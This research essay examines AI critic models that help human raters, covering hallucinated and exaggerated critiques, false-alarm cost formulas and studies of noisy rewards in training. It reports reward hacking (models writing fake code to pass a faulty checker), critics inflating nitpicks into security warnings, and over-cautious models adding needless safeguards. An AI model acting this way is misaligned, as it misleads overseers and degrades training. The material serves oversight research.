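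A critique's reason is also harder to separate from its claim than a fact-check's is. "This sentence is inaccurate" makes sense alone, but "this program is wrong" gives a rater almost nothing to use. To be useful without a reason, a critique has to name the fault, such as a crash on an empty list, and a rater who can test for that may not need the reason. So the benefit of reasons in fact-checking might not carry over to critiques, and neither might the harm.

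The fact-checks had no equivalent of a nitpick either. Raters gave each sentence one of several labels, which the researchers reduced to accurate or inaccurate, so a trivial slip counted the same as a serious error.

### Making a nitpick look serious

A reason for a nitpick usually describes a consequence, which makes the flaw seem to matter. For example, "This variable has an unclear name" is clearly a nitpick. Adding "which could lead a future developer to pass in unvalidated data and create a security hole" makes it sound like a warning, even though the addition contains no false claim about the code.

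Checking protects raters less here than it does against a hallucinated flaw. A rater who looks at the variable will find that its name really is unclear, which may make the rest of the comment more credible. The claimed consequence is hard to refute because it is only something that could happen. CriticGPT's warning about the error handling in the "/safedir" function had this form, and so did many of the security reports that curl's maintainers reclassified as ordinary bugs. The maintainers knew the project well enough to judge the consequence, but a rater reading unfamiliar code may be unable to.

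Stated reasons could also make a critique less convincing. A bare flag such as "error in line 12" leaves the rater to guess how serious the error is. If the critic adds that some readers may find the wording awkward, the rater can see that the problem is trivial. Explanations may therefore make nitpicks seem less serious when the critic describes the consequences honestly, and more serious when it exaggerates them. The experiments above cannot show which happens more often, because they tested only whether people accepted a claim, not how serious they thought the problem was.

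### A direct test

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that planted false or trivial criticisms and compared those given with reasons to those given without. Two studies cover parts of the question. Riley and colleagues planted unexplained false error marks in translations, and Tao and colleagues planted flawed suggestions in advice to students. But the studies used different participants and tasks, so comparing their acceptance rates would not show how a critic's reasons affect acceptance.

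A direct test would use three kinds of comment (true and serious flaws, hallucinated flaws and nitpicks), each with and without its reason. Every rater would see all six combinations but only one version of any given comment. Some would see the answers with no comment, to show how often people mark down the same passage unprompted. The two arguments predict different results:

| Kind of comment | If reasons expose false claims, adding one will | If reasons persuade, adding one will |
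|---|---|---|
| True, serious flaw | Raise acceptance | Raise acceptance |
| Hallucinated flaw | Lower acceptance | Raise acceptance |
| Nitpick | Lower its rated severity | Raise its rated severity |

The hallucinated flaws should come from real critic models, since flaws that researchers invent may be easier to spot. Experts would have to confirm that each claimed flaw is not real by running a test or consulting documentation. This would exclude false claims that even experts can't refute, so the experiment would probably underestimate how often raters believe hallucinated flaws. Some of the answers should be sound. Most of the comments should be true, because raters who see many false ones may become unusually suspicious.

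The researchers would record whether raters kept each comment, how severe they thought the flaw was, how they scored the answer and how long they took. Raters could score a nitpick's severity after reading only the fault and again after reading the claimed consequence, which would show directly whether the consequence inflated the severity score.

The researchers could show some raters an empty reason, such as a sentence that restates the claim in more words, to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of length. They could also sort the comments in advance by whether a rater can test the reason with the material provided. If both arguments are partly right, adding reasons should make raters accept fewer of the false comments whose reasons they can test and more of the others.

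Suppose raters accept 25% of hallucinated flaws when no reasons are given. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, the experiment would need about 330 judgments of each version, or about 2,000 across the six combinations. It would need more in practice, because one rater's judgments tend to resemble one another and because most of the comments should be true. At ten minutes each, the time it took to evaluate OpenAI's summaries, 2,000 separate reviews would take about 330 hours. At the fifty minutes that CriticGPT's contractors typically spent on a piece of code, they would take nearly 1,700 hours, although putting several comments on each answer would reduce this.

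## How many false critiques are worth tolerating

Critics that report more real flaws usually report more false ones too, so users have to decide how many false comments to allow. Trębacz and colleagues published a formula for deciding this for OpenAI's code reviewer.

### The value of one comment

The formula gives the expected value of showing a comment to a developer:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

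P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues do not put numbers on the costs, and they call their choice of balance "an opinionated guess".

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later debugging, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 because the developer starts on a needless fix. If a comment has probability p of being correct, it saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes, or 70p − 15. This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%, so a reviewer could be wrong almost four times out of five and still save time.

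In general, the break-even precision is (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm). It changes a great deal with the costs, as these invented cases show:

| Kind of comment | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Further minutes lost if false | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Disastrous bug | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
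| Ordinary bug, hard to check | 60 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Ordinary bug, false alarm breaks working code | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Nitpick | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |

A critic with perfect precision could still waste its readers' time, because a correct nitpick that saves 3 minutes isn't worth 5 minutes of checking. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook.

The break-even figure applies to each additional comment, while published precision figures are averages. In the comparison of two Anthropic models on 150 code reviews, 46% of the smaller model's findings were correct, but its 51 additional findings yielded only 12 more correct ones. Based on the times for an ordinary bug, each additional finding would save about a minute and a half on average, after subtracting the time spent checking it. If checking took 7 minutes instead of 5, the additional findings would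 take more time than they saved, although the average finding would still be well worth reading.

The formula also treats each comment separately, but a false alarm can make a reader ignore the next comment. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall partly to keep developers' trust.

### When the reader may believe the comment

A developer who acts on a false alarm often discovers the mistake, so a fixed cost in minutes is a reasonable approximation. A rater may never discover it, and a comment changes the rating, for better or worse, only if the rater accepts it. The formula for a rater therefore needs two acceptance rates:

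P(correct) × acceptance of true comments × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × acceptance of false comments × harm

Suppose correcting a rating is worth 60 minutes of a rater's time, spoiling one loses the same amount, and checking a comment takes 5 minutes. A rater who accepted every true comment and no false ones would benefit from the critic if more than about 8% of its comments were true, while a rater who accepted every comment would benefit only if more than about 54% were true.

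The students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues fell between these extremes. Those who only clicked to accept or reject adopted 81% of sound suggestions and 65% of flawed ones. Raters with those rates would need a critic with at least 50% precision. Students who had to write reasons adopted 86% of sound suggestions and 41% of flawed ones, which lowers the required precision to 39%. With a critic that is right half the time, having raters write reasons would be worthwhile if it took less than about nine minutes per comment. The students were revising proposals, not rating answers, so these figures only show how much the reader affects the result.

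A rater's ability to reject false comments can also change which critic is best. In this invented example, a cautious critic writes two comments on each flawed answer, 80% of them true, and a thorough critic writes six, 50% of them true. A careful rater accepts 80% of true comments and 10% of false ones, while a credulous rater accepts 90% of true comments and 60% of false ones.

| | True comments | False comments | Value to the careful rater | Value to the credulous rater |
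|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious critic | 1.6 | 0.4 | 64 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Thorough critic | 3 | 3 | 96 minutes | 24 minutes |

The thorough critic is better for careful raters but much worse for credulous ones. If raters accept 85% of true comments, the two critics are equally good when raters accept about a third of false ones. In experiments with planted errors, the professional translators were below that point, with acceptance rates of 13% to 25%, and the students who only clicked were above it, at 65%. A company would have to measure its own raters, perhaps by planting a few false comments. It could then use a setting like CriticGPT's length modifier to show longer critiques to the raters who reject false comments well.

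The example exaggerates the value of the thorough critic, because a rater who has already marked an answer down for one flaw gains less from a second. It also leaves out sound answers, on which every reported flaw is false or trivial. If the thorough critic wrote six false comments on a sound answer and the rater judged each independently, the careful rater would accept at least one 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), and the credulous rater almost always. With two false comments, the careful rater would accept at least one 19% of the time, and the credulous rater 84%.

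### Checks used in training and critics for people

Trębacz and colleagues tolerate false alarms in the automated checks that score a model's code during training, but they want a reviewer to be precise when people read its critiques. Their formula suggests that this is because nobody reads the results of an automated check, so its false alarms take people almost no time to verify and don't reduce anyone's trust.

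Wrong approvals and wrong rejections also affect the model being trained differently. A rater who accepts a hallucinated flaw in a sound answer wrongly rejects that answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving flawed answers teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting sound ones only withholds a reward.

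*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a deliberately strict check for mathematical proofs. An AI verifier examines each proof eight times, and the proof must pass all eight to be accepted. Suppose one examination misses the error in a flawed proof 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time. If the examinations were independent, the system would accept only 1.7% of flawed proofs but reject 34% of sound ones. A human author would struggle to tolerate that many false alarms, but a model in training can produce another proof.

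A critic can sometimes reduce wrong approvals without causing more wrong rejections. Elasky and colleagues had AI judges decide whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles were correct. The judge saw either the stronger model's defense of its answer alone or that defense and a critic's view. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the rate of wrong approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrong rejections about the same.

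The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked claims much less often once a critic had commented. To benefit from a critic, human raters may also need one that knows more than they do, and may need to routinely check what it writes. The study measured the accuracy of the judges' labels but did not train a model on them.

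Tolerating false alarms in training can also make a model worse. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that learns to pass an over-sensitive check may become overly cautious or write in a stylized way that frustrates users. For example, if a check keeps penalizing code for not handling impossible inputs, the model may learn to add needless safeguards to every function.

*RLNVR* (2025) reports an extreme case of this. The researchers penalized a model for several faults, including repetition and lack of variety, and the combined penalties outweighed the rewards for good writing. The model learned to copy its prompt and other familiar text because that was safest. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance. These penalties came from fixed rules, but a critic that raises several nitpicks about every ambitious answer could have a similar effect.

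### Random errors and consistent ones

How much harm accepted false critiques do in training depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that reward models during training. It concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to exploit may stop its progress or ruin its performance. These studies did not involve human raters, but the rewards play the same role as ratings.

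Random errors shrink the difference between the average rewards for sound and flawed answers. The difference is multiplied by

J = 1 − rate of wrong approvals − rate of wrong rejections.

Suppose raters without help approve 30% of flawed answers and reject 5% of sound ones, so J is 0.65. If a critic reduces wrong approvals to 15% but raises wrong rejections to 15%, J rises to 0.70. If wrong rejections rise to 25% instead, J falls to 0.60. By this measure, a critic is worth using if it lowers the rate of wrong approvals by more than it raises the rate of wrong rejections.

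Training may tolerate slightly more wrong rejections than that. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment that trained two models with the same J of 0.3. The model whose reward errors were mostly wrong rejections scored 16.0, and the one whose errors were mostly wrong approvals scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for training without errors.

Models can learn despite many random errors in their reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code, using test results as the reward, and reversed some of those results. When they reversed all the results for 20% of the questions, the model finished within about 1 point of one trained on correct results. The gap was about 2 points at 30% and much larger from 40%. The experiments were small, and the true gap at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

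These reversals affected every answer to a question, whereas an accepted false critique usually affects one. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results for 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing 10% of whole questions lowered it only to 0.891. The 0.864 comes from only two training runs, but it suggests that scattered false critiques could lower scores more than the main result implies.

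Reward models also tolerate random errors in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still picked the better answer on a standard test 80.4% of the time when 25% of its training labels were random, and 75.7% when half were, compared with 50% for guessing. A consistent shift in how raters used the scale made almost no difference. This supports the idea that a critic does little harm if it makes raters equally harsher toward every answer.

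A consistent error does more harm when it depends on what the answer contains. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn a bias that many raters share, and that more data does not reliably prevent this. In its example, the chance that raters prefer one of two answers rises from 50% to 53%. If this small shift recurs across a whole class of questions, training can reinforce the favored style until it becomes obvious.

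In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors directly by training small models on arithmetic with a faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker.

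A false complaint that a critic makes consistently resembles the rejected format, and its harm depends on what the model must give up to avoid it. If raters keep accepting a false claim that code needs extra type checks, the model can add them, which makes the code longer. But if the false claim is that a correct way of importing a library is wrong, the model can avoid the complaint only by writing worse code. Egashira and colleagues' format was easy to give up, so their result may understate the harm of wrong rejections in cases like the second.

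A cautious critic can also lead raters to consistently approve flawed work. If raters came to depend on CriticGPT and missed the kinds of error it had learned to leave out, the assistant could learn that those errors carry no penalty. This is one reason to accept some false comments from a critic that covers more kinds of error.

### Training on deliberately damaged critiques

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model performs after learning from faulty critiques. A model drafted a detailed description of a video, an expert critiqued the draft, and a model used the critique to revise it. If the revision was still wrong, the expert improved the critique. A second expert then checked the result.

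The researchers collected about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and revision, and kept 5,000 for testing. They used the rest to train an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to describe videos, judge descriptions and write critiques. They then used language models to damage the experts' critiques in one of three ways, and trained the model on each damaged version. Inaccurate critiques had a false point added or a correct detail replaced by a wrong one. Incomplete critiques lacked a necessary correction. Non-constructive critiques identified the error but not the fix, so "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white".

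| Critiques used in training | Describing videos | Judging descriptions | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts', checked by a second expert | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Experts', before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Non-constructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro after watching the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

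The first and last columns measure how closely the model's text matched the experts' wording, and the middle one shows how often it preferred the corrected description to the draft. Inaccurate critiques did the most harm on all three tasks. With them, the model judged descriptions slightly worse than chance and wrote descriptions no better than those of a model trained only on finished descriptions, which scored 12.0. The second expert's check raised judging accuracy by almost 17 points, so ordinary human mistakes also mattered.

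Cen and colleagues seem to have put errors into every critique they could, so their study compares kinds of error only when errors are very common. It does not show whether a model would still perform well if 5% or 20% of its critiques were inaccurate.

The result seems to conflict with the experiments on faulty rewards, in which wrong approvals did more harm than wrong rejections. The difference probably comes from how the model uses the critique. A model whose answer is wrongly rejected learns only that the answer scored badly, and it can try another, but a model trained to write critiques from false examples learns to make specific false claims. Companies can therefore tolerate fewer false comments when they train a critic on the text of critiques than when they use only the ratings.

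### The experiment that would find the best balance

McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know which balance between finding bugs and avoiding spurious comments would be best for training an assistant. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings with each critic setting, train an assistant on each set and compare the assistants, which they called "prohibitively expensive". If each set needed 10,000 reviews at fifty minutes each, comparing CriticGPT's four settings with unassisted raters would take almost 42,000 hours. They assumed instead that helping raters catch more bugs would lead to a better assistant.

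No later study seems to have run this experiment with human raters, but several have trained models with AI critics. *ACT as Human* (2025) had one AI model label images and others check the labels, then trained a classifier on the result. With the best of six checkers, the classifier was 1.67 points less accurate than one trained on human labels, and with the worst it was 2.67 points less accurate. The small difference suggests that training can tolerate an imperfect critic on a simple task where each label is easy to check.

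In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticized a stronger one, which then revised its answers. On difficult science questions, the stronger model found a correct answer within four attempts 74.8% of the time without critiques and 77.3% with them. When the researchers chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the figure fell to 68.2%. On a test of following instructions, the model still improved with these misleading critiques, from 72.3% to 81.6%, perhaps because revising helped in itself. Before training on the critiques, the researchers kept only those that were relevant and led to a correct revision. This requires knowing the correct answer, and companies often don't know it for the work they ask people to rate.

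In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to critique two answers before choosing the better one. Like the proof verifier of Shao and colleagues, such a model can be rewarded for making the right choice for a bad reason. Li and colleagues used 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should make and checks whether the reward model's critique covers them. Reward models trained this way did better than the alternatives on all seven tests.

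Their scoring counts a misstated point twice as heavily against a critique as an omitted one. A critique that makes three of four expected points scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it gets the fourth wrong. But the score covers only the expected points, so a critique can add a hallucinated flaw about something else without lowering its score.
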